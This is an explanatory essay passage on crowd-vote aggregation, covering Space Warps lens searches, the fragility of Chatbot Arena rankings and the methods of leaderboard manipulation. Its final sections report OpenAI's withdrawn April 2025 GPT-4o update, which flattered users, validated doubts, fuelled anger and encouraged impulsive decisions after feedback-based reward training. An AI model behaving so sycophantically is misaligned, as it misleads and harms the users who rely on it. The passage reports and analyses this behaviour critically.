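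Sonnenfeld and colleagues note that in earlier Space Warps searches, the probability that an image contained a lens typically settled after 11 classifications if it did and four if it did not. They used this to set the rules for the HSC search, which retired a galaxy once it had at least four classifications and a probability below one in 100,000, and retired any remaining galaxy after 30 classifications.

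Sonnenfeld and colleagues also made the test images more varied and divided the simulated lenses into easy and hard ones. About 90% of the easy lenses ended with a probability above 0.5, but only a third of the hard ones did. Roughly 60% of the simulated lenses were easy, so the search recovered about two-thirds overall. That figure depends on the mix of easy and hard lenses, and nobody knows how many real lenses are as hard to see as the hard simulations, so the team does not estimate what share of the real lenses it found.

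Images unlike the test set are even harder to account for. Nearly all the simulated lenses in the HSC search had blue arcs, and the volunteers' votes missed a promising lens with a red source, which was kept only because one volunteer pointed it out in the forum. The scarcity of red examples may not fully explain the miss, because volunteers in the first search found red arcs after training mostly on blue ones. The forum and a lens-finding program together found 11 probable lenses that the votes had missed, but any lens that all three missed would be absent from the record.

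The HSC search also overestimated how likely its candidates were to be lenses. It gave 1,577 galaxies a probability above 0.5, so at least half of them should have been lenses. Nine experts graded the images and judged that 980, or 62%, were not even possible lenses. The experts were also working from images and may have made mistakes, but a spiral arm that looks like an arc can fool many volunteers in the same way.

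### Leaderboards built on human votes

Public leaderboards of language models also combine votes from large crowds, but they have no known answers to check the votes against. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for one or calls a tie. The site fits a Bradley–Terry score for each model to all the votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side, and displays the scores as Elo-style ratings.

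Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, tested how much such rankings depend on a few votes. Their method works in four steps:

1. Take two models with similar scores, one inside the top group and one just outside it.
2. Estimate how much the gap between their scores would change if each vote were removed.
3. Remove the few votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead.
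4. Fit all the scores again and see whether the order has changed.

In one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model. The method used to find such votes confirms each reported change by refitting the ranking without them, but it can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the order.

The two votes were chosen to do the most damage, and removing two at random would almost never change which model ranks first. The result mainly shows how close the top two models were. The dataset covers 64 models, so if the votes were spread evenly, each model would have about 1,800. One vote would then move a model's score by about 0.2 points on the chess rating scale, and removing two votes between the leaders could close a gap of at most about 0.8 points. The random error in that gap would be about 12 points. By this estimate the two models were tied,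 and one ranked first more or less by chance.

More votes would eventually separate closely scored models, but if two models really differ by one point, each would need roughly a million votes before the difference clearly exceeded the random error. A leaderboard's scores can therefore be reliable even when it is uncertain which model is best.

Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, were more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because its annotators were experts and its prompts were carefully written. But they also find that robustness depends on the gaps between models' scores, which may simply have been larger in MT-bench. Rankings based on language models' votes were no more or less fragile overall than those based on human votes.

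Some votes may also be dishonest. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) treats this separately from robustness, since someone who wants a particular ranking can choose which votes to change. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) examine three ways a company could raise its own model's ranking: casting strategic votes, entering prompts that suit the model, and submitting other models to the leaderboard. Each could raise the model by up to 15 to 20 places, and all three together could raise it by up to 45.

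Submitting other models could help, possibly because new entrants change which comparisons determine the scores. This can change the order, as in the earlier example with four essays.

Fleisig and colleagues show that these attacks can work, but they don't show that companies have used them. Chatbot Arena may have made manipulation easier by telling companies when testing of their models began and which aliases the models appeared under. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports these disclosures but did not investigate whether anyone had taken advantage of them.

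### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The clearest record of user feedback going wrong comes from OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

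OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A small change in weights can be enough to reverse what a model learns. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the main signal but two points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings 20%, the flattering answer is 0.4 points worse overall. With weights of 60% and 40%, it is 0.2 points better, and training makes flattery more common. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not given the real weights in its account.)

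OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences and usage compared well with those for the old one. If users enjoy being flattered, a flattering model will do better on a test that measures what they enjoy. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery.

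Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The OpenAI statement that gave this explanation, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a lack of feedback is unlikely to have been the problem.

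OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

### How many rounds, and what caused the changes

The theory of repeated updating often concerns the number of rounds, so it helps to know how many real systems go through. The first stage of Space Warps lasted about 5,000 hours with one update a night, or roughly 200 rounds. The HSC search also updated once a day, for about 60 rounds.

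OpenAI reported on 2 May 2025 that it had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its language model GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Each update involved further training after the model's initial training on text.

The count of five updates can't be used to test whether a few rounds are enough, because an update may not be a round as Kim and colleagues use the term. Their policy comes close to its target after three rounds of labels on its own latest outputs. The count doesn't show how many labels each update used or whether people had rated the previous version's answers, and a single update could contain many smaller cycles of rating and training.

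It is even harder to tell from such records why a system improved or got worse. The return to the old version is good evidence that the April update as a whole made GPT-4o more flattering. It doesn't show which part was responsible, because OpenAI introduced and reversed several changes together, including the new use of feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed.

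Separating the effects of those three changes, including any interactions between them, would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination of included and omitted changes. OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, and all three had looked beneficial. But those tests could not have separated the changes' effects on flattery unless they had measured it.
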